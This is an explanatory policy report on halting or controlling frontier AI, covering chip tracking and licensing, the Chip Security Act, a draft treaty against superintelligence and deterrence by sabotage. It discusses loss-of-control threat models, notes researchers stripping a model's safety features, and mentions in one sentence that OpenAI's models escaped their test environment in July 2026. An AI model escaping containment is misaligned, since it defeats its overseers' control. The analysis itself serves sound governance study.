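Several groups worked on the hardware during 2024. Scher and Thiergart cite Aarne and colleagues, among others, on the chip security that remote checks would need, and Petrie and colleagues on the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. In a FlexHEG, a secure processor sits beside the AI chip and carries out rules the parties have agreed on. It can save a snapshot of the AI chip's memory for comparison with the work the owner declared, or control which other chips the AI chip connects to. A protective enclosure destroys the chip if it detects tampering. The flexibility is useful because governments could change the rules without replacing the hardware.

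In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. They also concluded that the vast majority of the verification methods they reviewed still needed years of research. In 2025, Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledged that some of their mechanisms, particularly the hardware changes, were not ready for use.

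The closest thing to these proposals in commercial use two years later was monitoring software. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, which customers install on their servers, reads data about the chips and sends it to an Nvidia cloud service, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). On Nvidia's two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, it can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine and its configuration unaltered. A licence system would need this kind of proof of identity, but Fleet Intelligence only reads data and has no meter that stops the chip when permission runs out.

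The software can help establish where a chip is. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes a method that uses data from the chip and the time messages take to cross the network. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if a reply arrives within one millisecond of the request, the chip must be less than 100 kilometres away. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem more distant, but can't make the signal travel faster. Scher and Thiergart identify the chip's private key as the main weakness, because anyone who extracted it could send signed replies from a computer in the approved location.

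Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that such checks are accurate to within about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not always enough to pick out one building in a cluster of data centres.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out AI computing. Nvidia gave no start date. It told customers that the tool already covered more than 100,000 chips, fewer than the largest single data centres contain.

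### What the Chip Security Act requires

The Chip Security Act, H.R. 3447, is meant to help find smuggled chips. Tom's Hardware reports that US authorities believe billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips have reached Chinese buyers through intermediaries. That is a reason to be cautious about the claim that chips are easy to trace, though proponents can fairly answer that nobody required a tracking system when those chips were sold.

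Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). In June, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed adding a revised version to the annual defence bill.

Under that text, the secretary of commerce would have one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-centre AI chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism must enable reliable verification of whether somebody has illegally diverted the chip to a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or another country that the secretary names. The secretary could accept any of these:

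- periodic audits or stock counts at the customer's site
- periodic statements from a US-based company, or another company the secretary considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for
- location checks based on the time a chip takes to answer a trusted server
- another method that gives similar confidence

An exporter might therefore comply without putting anything new in the chip. The secretary would also be allowed, but not required, to make companies report when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, and to keep a record of each exported chip's location and user.

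The text would not create an off-switch. It does not direct the secretary to require anything that may hinder a chip's capability, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing would disable a chip outside a permitted area). It also does not direct the secretary to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware, or to apply the rules to chips inside the United States, where many of the largest AI developers have their data centres.

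CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defence of the bill, goes too far in claiming that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The wording only rules out reading the bill as an instruction to require them. Another clause preserves the secretary's existing export-control powers, so a future secretary who wanted a shutdown function would have to look for authority in those powers.

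The bill could still help a licensing authority, which would need to know which chips exist and who has them. The optional record would supply part of this information for exported chips. The blogger Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the record should be compulsory because it could later help verify a treaty. Rehman also notes that "periodic" inspections need not be surprise inspections, so a smuggler might have time to move chips back before the auditors came. Under the March text, improved mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after enactment.

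The bill's estimated cost also reflects its modest purpose. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the Commerce Department would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at a total cost of $12 million up to 2031. That could pay for writing rules and reports, but a service that renewed licences for millions of chips around the clock would need much more.

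By 4 December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to include the measure in the final defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. They had not yet published the final text, and Congress had not passed the bill.

### The objections from Nvidia and China

In the summer of 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export controls. The regulator claimed that US experts had revealed functions for tracking Nvidia's chips and shutting them down remotely. It demanded documents about the alleged backdoor, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*.

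That August, in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, denied the accusation and urged American policymakers not to require such functions. He called a built-in switch "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", since one flaw could disable machines everywhere. He compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake after selling the car. He cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption device with built-in government access that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and it damaged users' trust.

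Some of this argument addresses broader proposals than the ones described here. Reber lists MRI scanners, air-traffic radar and game consoles among the products that use Nvidia's chips. Sastry and colleagues would exclude consumer hardware and other small-scale computing from controls, which should exempt most of those products. A licence on data-centre chips would still affect hospitals and scientists who rent them. Reber also objects to secret backdoors, but a licence system could have a published design that outside researchers test before any chip goes on sale. The Clipper Chip's flaws are a good reason to require this.

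His point about a single point of failure is harder to answer, but how serious it is depends on the design. If chips obey a stop command, a thief who steals the signing key can shut down every chip at once, but if they run on renewable licences, the thief can only issue licences, which keeps chips running against the authority's wishes. An attacker could then cause a mass shutdown only by disabling the authority until the existing licences ran out, and 30-day licences would give the authority some time to recover. Flaws in the chip's own licence-checking code would remain a danger under either design. Renewable licences therefore seem clearly better for routine control, although they are too slow for emergencies unless they expire very quickly.

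Buyers' trust is a harder problem, because a sound design would not solve it. A foreign ministry that ran its services on licensed chips would depend on the US government, or whoever issued the licences, to keep renewing them. The ministry could reasonably worry about this, since the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 cut off foreign users within a day. The H20 dispute suggests that even the suspicion of a switch can cause trouble for a supplier.

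The sponsors of the Chip Security Act see a benefit for buyers too. Office of Rep. Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), the original text, argues that better detection of smuggling could allow more flexible export controls, with larger and quicker shipments to international partners. A country that can't get enough advanced chips might well accept tracking in exchange for more of them, but it would probably be less willing to accept a shutdown function, especially if another supplier offered chips without one.

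The industry's technical objections to tracking have become less convincing. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the Act, said Nvidia representatives had privately told him that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Fifteen months after Reber presented optional, user-controlled software as the responsible alternative to a kill switch, Nvidia was making its own tracking software compulsory for some customers. It remains unsettled whether a shutdown function would be secure, which is a much harder engineering problem than locating a chip.

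### Chips beyond control

A licence has to withstand an owner who can take the chip apart. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state. Giving every chip its own key limits the damage, because extracting one key unlocks only one chip. If that took a skilled team a week, nobody could unlock 40,000 chips in time to be useful. A flaw in the licence-checking software that all the chips share would be far worse, because it could unlock all of them.

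Some dangerous work needs very little hardware. Sastry and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety features from Meta's open-weight Llama 2 Chat model with $200 and a single chip. Controls aimed at large clusters would not prevent that.

The controls would also miss chips from makers outside the system. Sastry and colleagues warn that restricting access to American chips gives China a stronger reason to build its own supply chain, which would eventually leave fewer chips under the controls. Huizenga's text allows for the commercial side of this problem. It would let the secretary waive the tracking requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness, existing export powers had not dealt with competing foreign chips, and the requirements were inconsistent with national security.

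Owners could add a secure processor to some chips already in use, but they would have to cooperate or let inspectors into their data centres. Otherwise, the share of chips with shutdown controls grows only as owners buy new chips and retire old ones.

Suppose, for illustration, that 10 million AI chips are in use when a mandate takes effect, and that every new chip has a working licence system. Suppose also that the total grows by 50% a year, owners retire 10% of their chips each year and nobody retrofits the old ones. After one year, 9 million of the 15 million chips in use are old ones, so 40% are controlled. After *t* years, the controlled share is 1 − (0.9 ÷ 1.5)ᵗ.

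The table also shows what happens if the total grows by only 20% a year, or if it grows by 50% but a fifth of new chips come from manufacturers outside the mandate.

| Years after mandate | Old chips still in use | Controlled share, 50% growth | Controlled share, 20% growth | Controlled share, 50% growth, a fifth of new chips exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 million | 40% | 25% | 32% |
| 2 | 8.1 million | 64% | 44% | 51% |
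| 3 | 7.3 million | 78% | 58% | 63% |
| 4 | 6.6 million | 87% | 68% | 70% |
| 5 | 5.9 million | 92% | 76% | 74% |

Rapid growth in chip production raises the controlled share of chips quickly, and the controlled share of computing power would be higher still because newer chips are faster. But even when 92% of chips are under control, the remaining 5.9 million old chips would be enough for nearly 150 clusters of 40,000. Most would be spread among many owners and too slow to compete at the frontier, but they could run copies of an existing model for years. If a fifth of new chips are always exempt, the controlled share can never rise above 80%.

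Under these assumptions, delaying the mandate would leave many more uncontrolled chips in use. If engineers and legislators needed three more years to prepare it, and the number of chips kept growing by 50% a year, there would be almost 34 million uncontrolled chips when it took effect. About 20 million of them would still be in use five years later.

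## The case for an international ability to halt AI

Chip licences can stop AI worldwide only if governments agree on when to refuse them. Even the United States could not delay AI development for long by itself. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, they expect another country to catch up within a couple of years.

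They belong to the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. The team thinks that if companies soon build artificial superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task), it will by default escape human control and probably wipe out humanity. The team wants a halt because of this belief, but its case for having the ability to halt does not depend on it.

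### Building the option without using it

Barnett and Scher accept that governments are not ready to halt AI development, so their main request is to keep the option open. Someone who finds loss of control far-fetched may still want to keep terrorists away from a model that helps with biological weapons, and monitoring chips and training runs would help with that too.

The reasoning resembles buying insurance. Let *p* be the chance that governments will one day need a halt, and *L* the loss that a timely halt would prevent. Let *C* be the cost of building and running the system, *q* the chance that somebody abuses it and *H* the harm from that abuse. The option is worth having if

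*pL* > *C* + *qH*.

If *L* is human extinction, even a small *p* can justify a large cost, so doubters might agree. But people who put *p* near zero still have to count *C* and *qH* in full. The argument should therefore persuade people who are unsure about the danger much more than people who are confident there is none, and it weakens for everyone if the system is easy to abuse.

Barnett and Scher divide a halt into three stages. Governments would first deal with any emergency, such as a model that had copied itself outside its developer's computers. They would then pause for months or years while they negotiated and set up verification. A moratorium lasting years or decades would follow. The United States might start the pause alone if its lead were large enough, and use the time to get China to join.

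Much of this still needs designing. Barnett and Scher's roughly 400 research questions include whether an American president could legally stop AI development tomorrow, and how to balance false alarms against acting too late. The second question matters because a government that halted AI for no good reason would find it harder to get support the next time.

### What the draft agreement would restrict

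In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published a full draft treaty to prevent artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The treaty would go well beyond preserving the option to halt AI, since countries that joined would have to stop large training runs immediately.

The limits depend on how many computing operations a training run uses:

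| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in writing, and it may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Banned, with the same possible exceptions |

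These limits are strict: the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times the ceiling, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above the ceiling by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, partly because nobody could recall the open-weight ones, but they could not retrain them on a large scale. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit training operations instead. They set the ceiling low because better training methods could produce more capable models with the same number of operations.

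Countries would have 120 days to move AI chips into declared, monitored buildings. This would apply to any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach the ceiling of 10²⁴, so a small unmonitored group would be of little use for breaking the ban. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach the ceiling in under three hours.

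Inspectors would use cameras, power readings and reruns of declared work to check that chips were running existing models and not training new ones. If they could not tell, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Officials would also track new chips from the factory to a monitored building, and could cap production to prevent countries from stockpiling chips before leaving the treaty.

The research ban is the most intrusive part. It would cover better ways of training general-purpose models, methods for spreading training over many sites, and more efficient AI chips. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue if it did not advance general abilities. Scher and colleagues call the ban regrettable but necessary, because the computing needed to reach a given ability has fallen about threefold a year. Single inventions can speed this up. Scher and colleagues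 cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold.

They think governments could enforce a research ban because few people can advance frontier AI. The leading companies have perhaps 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred may be critical. They cite as a precedent the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when private citizens produced it. But American courts never settled whether that rule was constitutional, and a ban on AI research would affect a much larger and more open field than nuclear weapons research.

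### Enforcement and the use of force

A new technical body would run the system under an Executive Council, whose first two members would be the United States and China. A country that suspected another of cheating would first ask it for an explanation. The accused country would have 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer. The Council could then order an inspection, with access within 24 hours. If it found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, make the country give up chips, or call for sanctions.

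If there was credible evidence that somebody was trying to build superintelligence, a member country could take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes. Except in emergencies, it would first have to try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It would also have to publish its reasons as soon as security allowed and state what would end the operation, and it could not use the operation to take territory. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

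The public dispute over using force to halt AI dates from March 2023, when MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* magazine that governments should ban large training runs worldwide and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He was proposing that states enforce an international ban, not that private citizens attack laboratories, but critics were alarmed that he would risk a war to enforce it. The draft keeps his basic idea and adds conditions. Scher and colleagues say that most treaties leave such threats implicit, and that stating them explicitly makes the deterrent clearer and its limits firmer.

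They are probably right about clarity, but the limits look weak. The Council acts only by consensus, and the draft makes no exception for a member under suspicion. China or the United States could therefore block an inspection of a site on its own soil, or a finding that its own airstrike had been unjustified. Between the two countries that matter most, the treaty would depend on each side's spies and its willingness to act alone. Scher and colleagues partly intend this, since they expect both countries to insist on checking for themselves.

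The promise not to retaliate would also not bind countries outside the treaty, even though the draft allows strikes on them. A nuclear-armed country outside it might well respond as it would to any other attack. The legal basis for strikes is also doubtful. The draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and many governments would deny that training a model is an armed attack.

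### A pause button and shared keys

The Compute Pause Button, proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues, has the narrower aim of temporarily stopping training runs above a computing limit. It is a set of measures rather than a single device. Some work through hardware, for example by capping how many operations a group of chips can perform. Others track chips and the customers who use them, and the rest are laws such as export controls and production quotas. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare the three groups to the legs of a tripod, because the system would probably collapse if any one were missing. Chip limits would not stop a buyer whose chips nobody could trace, and tracing would achieve little if there were no laws to enforce.

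They also want each measure to have a rule, a way to enforce it and a way to check compliance. They compare this to income tax, where the law sets the rate, employers deduct the tax from wages, and auditors look for cheating. An expert panel would lower the computing limit as training methods improved. For instance, if a new model matched an older one's test results with a tenth of the computing, the panel might cut the limit to a tenth of its previous level. The button mainly targets training, so it would be a poor way to stop a model already in use.

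Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, mentions a stronger arrangement from earlier proposals, in which signatories would hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure and any one of them could halt development by withholding its key. Scher and colleagues discuss two versions in their commentary. In one, the United States and China would install kill switches in each other's data centres, so that either could permanently shut off the other's chips. In the other, new chips would need continuing approval from several countries. The treaty text requires neither version. It only lists a remote shut-off controlled by the Executive Council as a possible monitoring method.

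Shared keys would solve some of the enforcement problem. A country could respond to cheating by withholding its approval, without winning a vote or launching a strike, and the cheat would lose the use of its declared chips. This also seems much safer than a permanent shut-off, because the countries could restart the chips after a mistake.

But every extra key-holder raises the chance of a halt that the others don't want. Suppose each holder has a 5% chance per year of withholding its key for a bad reason, such as a trade dispute, and that the holders act independently. With two holders, the chance of an unwanted halt in a given year is about 10%. With ten, it is 40%. Requiring three of the ten to refuse would cut it to about 1%, though the true figure would be higher because allies often act together. A country with good evidence of cheating would also have to convince two others before it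 could force a halt.

The keys would not affect chips that a country had hidden. Finke assumes the less favourable case, in which signatories have no such keys and comply mostly to protect their reputations.

### How governments could lose the option

An option to halt AI is only useful if it still works when governments want to use it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, identifies 15 ways governments could lose it, and rates five as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult and four as reversible. A government that had refused foreign inspectors could later admit them, but researchers who had discovered a better training method would still know how to use it.

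The spread of hardware is one of the difficult cases. Most AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres, but smuggling and secret government stockpiles could hide too much of it. As with chips that lack licence controls, the number of hidden chips matters, not their share of the total. Barnett thinks tracking new chips is considerably easier than finding those already sold, because so few factories make chips.

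Better training methods would be harder to deal with, since they let people do more with the chips they have. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. The table shows, for both ends of that range, how long it would be before somebody could use 16 chips to train the equal of a model that now needs 100,000, in the same training time. Sixteen chips is the largest group that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored. The table also shows how long it would take if a research ban made progress ten times slower.

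| Yearly fall in computing needed | Research continues freely | Progress ten times slower |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 8 years | 80 years |
| 60 times | 2 years | 21 years |

On the faster estimate, a treaty that controlled only chips might be useless within about two years. Adding a successful research ban could keep the treaty effective for decades. This supports Barnett's view that governments would need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

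The slowdown in the table is optimistic but not absurd. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that a ban would cut frontier research effort to 1–10% of its earlier level, and calls the figure speculative. Progress might fall by less than effort, because the remaining researchers could concentrate on the best ideas or have AI systems do the work.

Barnett is most concerned that somebody will train a catastrophically dangerous model before any halt begins. Running a model takes few chips, so inspectors who had been looking for huge training runs would then have to find every small machine that could run it. The developer could promise to delete the model, but other countries could not confirm that every copy was gone. This is a strong argument for acting before such a model exists.

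It is harder to say how much time is left. Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could substantially help to build a harmful successor, or if somebody could modify it to do so. People could reasonably disagree about whether such a model already exists. The draft treaty would let existing models keep running because, as of August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think using them could do much to advance superintelligence. That judgment needs to be reconsidered after OpenAI's models escaped their test environment in July 2026.

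Barnett thinks governments may be unable to recognise the point of no return, so he recommends caution. He gives no date or probability for losing the option to halt AI. The direction of most of the trends he describes seems well supported, but his ratings of how reversible they are rest on judgment.

### When a halt would end

The draft treaty has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the halt once researchers had spent years successfully solving problems in AI alignment and agreed that their methods would work on a superintelligence. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Changing the treaty would need the consent of every Executive Council member, so the halt would continue if China thought the problem was solved but the United States did not.

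Finke compared major agreements on weapons and the environment, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. None defines success and ends when the parties achieve it. Most only have rules for a country leaving early. This is less of a problem for a treaty against biological weapons, because nobody expects to need those weapons later. An AI halt would hold back something that most signatories eventually want.

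Finke proposes a fixed initial period in which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safe development. Governments could then raise the computing limit in steps as developers met those conditions. He thinks the conditions should above all track the real danger, even if that makes them harder to verify. This seems sensible, because companies would have a strong incentive to pass any simple test, whether or not their models had become safer.

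If the treaty lasted for a fixed period, companies that expected it to lapse could prepare for a burst of development on the day it ended, and lobbyists would know when to press governments. Letting a council of experts decide when to lift the limit would avoid a deadline, but governments might weigh the risks differently and resent being overruled. For example, the council might keep the limit because it was worried about extinction, while a government worried mainly about unemployment thought the problem was solved.

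Finke and the draft treaty also differ on how quickly a country could leave. The draft requires 12 months' notice, and the departing country would have to give up its large groups of AI chips or permanently disable them. Finke recommends four months, roughly the shortest time anybody has taken to build a frontier data centre. He worries that a country outside the treaty might suddenly buy enough chips to catch up, and the signatories would need to respond before it finished its data centre.

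The shorter period fits his assumption that signatories can't monitor outsiders' chips or switch off each other's. It would suit the draft treaty poorly, because inspectors would need time to confirm that a departing country had given up its chips. However, a country leaving to build more powerful AI would have little reason to hand them over. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions.

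### Secret projects and countries outside the treaty

The most practical objection to a halt is that somebody would cheat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s, because these use a lot of power and give off a lot of heat. They are unsure whether agencies could find one with 1,000, and expect groups of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

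They also estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A secret project with 1,000 of those chips could reach the treaty's ceiling in 12 days, but the ceiling is deliberately far below the largest modern training runs. The same project would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶ operations, so inspectors would have a lot of time to catch small-scale cheating, as long as training methods don't improve too much in the meantime.

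Research is easier to hide. Scher cites an analysis of two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, that found researchers had developed about half of the new methods behind them with less computing power than eight H100s provide. He knows of no way to find every group of chips that small. But many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so a secret team would eventually need more chips to learn which of its methods were useful.

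Scher lists 28 measures that could help, including interviews with researchers, auditors inside AI companies and rewards for whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects. He also points to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets members demand short-notice inspections that the host cannot refuse. No member has ever used this right. A power that looks strong in a treaty may be too provocative to use. The inspections in the draft AI treaty would be weaker still, because either of the two leading countries could block them.

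For countries that refused to join, Scher and colleagues rely on pressure and rewards. Members could buy AI chips and run them under supervision, while sales to non-members would be refused by default. That should work on a country that depends on imported chips. It would put less pressure on a country that could make its own, which is another reason the treaty needs China to join.

### Lost benefits, concentrated power and political will

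A halt would delay useful inventions along with dangerous ones. Scher and colleagues admit that it would cost industry and investors money, and that the United States would give up its lead. They reply that people could keep using existing models and developing specialised ones. They also argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would be far more risk than governments accept from nuclear power or any other technology.

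That reply depends on the 10% figure. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, in which 38% put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more. Most respondents therefore gave a lower figure. The question assumed that AI would come to outperform people at every task. Even a 1% chance would be a terrible risk, but a lower figure makes it harder to justify a halt lasting decades over a shorter pause, or over waiting until the danger is clearer. Against waiting, Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce the first dangerous model.

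A halt could also help authoritarian governments, since it would give officials new powers to monitor computers and question scientists. Scher and colleagues accept this but think continuing to develop AI would be worse. They expect that if a company managed to build a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history.

They may be right, but the comparison is incomplete. Monitoring would begin immediately, while the danger they compare it with depends on somebody building a superintelligence and keeping control of it. Barnett and Scher themselves rate the risk of locking in a harmful regime as medium under an international halt, the same as under today's light regulation. Their case is strongest on loss of control, misuse and war, where they rate the halt much better.

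None of these proposals assumes that governments are ready to act. Scher and colleagues say that, as of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. The precedents are only modestly encouraging. Governments have banned biological weapons and phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but Barnett and Scher concede that AI is much more useful in the short term and harder to monitor.

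Scher and colleagues therefore propose a gradual route to the treaty. The United States and China would start with a joint declaration, research into verification and limited disclosures about their chips. They would then add secure communication channels, yearly confidential reports on their most important AI systems and advance notice of major training runs. They would not negotiate a ban on large runs until the third stage, when they would also test whether they could verify it.

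The first two stages are much closer than the full treaty to the option Barnett and Scher asked for. They would cost little and would be useful even if no halt followed, because each country would know more about what the other was building. But a hotline or a joint declaration would not limit anyone's training runs. Two governments that went no further would still have to negotiate the ban, inspections and penalties after an emergency had begun.

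## The case for deterring states by threatening their AI projects

Governments that can't agree on a halt can still try to deter one another by threatening to disable any AI project that comes too close to superintelligence. They can make this threat without a treaty or special chips.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this kind of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state would see its survival threatened if a rival was about to gain sole control of a superintelligence. The rival might use it to invent weapons that nobody else could match, or lose control of it, which would put every country in danger. They therefore expect the state to sabotage the project before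 the rival finishes. Every major power can work this out, so each should expect its own bid for sole control to fail.

Delaney points out in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that this is both a prediction and a recommendation. Hendrycks and colleagues predict that great powers will threaten each other's AI projects whatever anyone advises. They also recommend making this standoff as stable as possible, so that the United States and China develop AI slowly and safely together. Someone could accept the prediction and still think the standoff would be a disaster.

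### The ladder of responses

A state would escalate in steps, beginning with covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities that threaten things unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest step gives the rival a chance to back down and lets the attacker see whether stronger action is needed.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, lists measures meant to keep the escalation ladder stable. Governments would tell each other which kinds of AI development they might attack, tie those warnings to concrete security interests, and keep talking as the technology changed. They would allow some inspection of data centres, perhaps with AI doing much of the checking, and verify where chips were. They would also avoid protecting their own AI projects so heavily that a rival thought they were preparing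 a bid for dominance. Delaney suggests that supporters of deterrence should want data centres in remote places, away from military bases and essential services, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

Hendrycks and Khoja see this deterrence as temporary. They hope it would hold for some years, until governments could adopt an arrangement they could better verify.

### Denial and punishment

A state can deter a rival in two ways. Deterrence by denial convinces the rival that its action will fail, as when a country arms an ally so heavily that an invasion looks hopeless. Deterrence by punishment convinces the rival that even a successful action will leave it worse off, as when a country threatens sanctions against an invader.

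MAIM is mainly deterrence by denial, because the threat is to stop the project from succeeding. Its most escalatory threats are deterrence by punishment. For example, an attack on a rival's navy would not disable a training run, but it might do enough harm that the rival decides to end the run.

Hendrycks and Khoja stress that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, or on the victim knowing who attacked it. This holds for denial, because sabotage ruins a training run whether or not the victim knows who did it. It fits less well with their claim that states can use early sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. A government that can't tell who damaged its data centre, or mistakes the damage for an accident, won't know who is warning it or what it is supposed to stop doing.

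### When the threat prevents a race

A small game shows how reliable the threat has to be. State A leads in AI and must decide whether to race for sole control. State B can try to disable A's project. Each outcome has an invented score, from 0 for subjugation to 100 for dominance.

| Outcome | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 50 | 50 |
| A races and succeeds | 100 | 0 |
| A races and B disables the project | 30 | 30 |

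In the last row, A has lost its investment and B has to worry about revenge.

Let *d* be A's estimate of the chance that B would disable the project in time. Racing is worth 100(1 − *d*) + 30*d* to A, which simplifies to 100 − 70*d*. Holding back is worth 50, so the threat deters A only if *d* is above about 71%.

That figure is hard to reach, because B has to see the project, recognise that A has crossed a line, be able to reach the target, act before it is too late, and be willing to go through with it. If A thinks B has a 90% chance of meeting each of these five conditions, and the chances are independent, *d* is only 59% and A races. To deter A, each chance would have to be nearly 94%.

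The result also depends on what A expects to gain and lose:

| What A expects | Score if the race succeeds | Score if B disables the project | *d* needed to deter A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 100 | 30 | 71% |
| A would lose only the project | 100 | 50 | 100% |
| A fears losing control of its own AI | 70 | 30 | 50% |
| B's attack would lead to a wider war | 100 | −50 | 33% |

The second row corresponds to an objection that Hendrycks and Khoja quote from researchers at RAND. A state ends up without its project whether it gives the project up or has it sabotaged, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would help even against a rival determined to race. It would push the rival towards less dangerous methods, make it spend money on protection instead of research, and expose its intentions. Slowing a race and making it safer would be useful, but much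 less so than preventing one.

The third row helps their case more. If A's leaders believed that racing might end with nobody in control, even a moderately reliable threat could be enough. The bottom row shows why threatening wider punishment is both tempting and dangerous. It can work when B is fairly unlikely to succeed, but only because failure would mean a war.

Delaney's estimates give a rough idea of where *d* might be. Treating the United States as the leader, he gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone built a superintelligence. He gives a 60% chance that, if China did expect this, its sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months. The chance of both is 42%. Even if a six-month delay counted as disabling the project, that would deter A only in the bottom row of the table. Delaney then gives a 60% chance that the United States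 would back down rather than risk a world war, so the whole prediction has about a 25% chance of coming true. These are one analyst's guesses, and he assumes the three are largely independent.

### Can a rival see the project and recognise the danger?

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that reliably monitoring a rival's progress is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. Large data centres are easy to find, but satellite photographs don't show what the chips inside are doing. A state would need spies, hackers or inspectors to learn how capable a rival's newest model is.

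Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to spy effectively on rivals' AI projects, because intelligence agencies already have strong reasons to watch foreign AI companies, most of which have lax security. They also think the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that this second argument is circular. A state that needs inspections to know how far a rival has progressed can't credibly threaten to attack when the rival crosses a line. It would have to back its demand for inspections with some other threat, which brings back deterrence by punishment.

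If deterrence relies on weak security, the weaknesses that let China watch an American project could also let criminals steal the model. Delaney notes that people who favour this kind of deterrence might advise companies against the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could keep watching and use cyberattacks instead of missiles. A company trying to keep its model weights away from terrorists would find that advice hard to accept.

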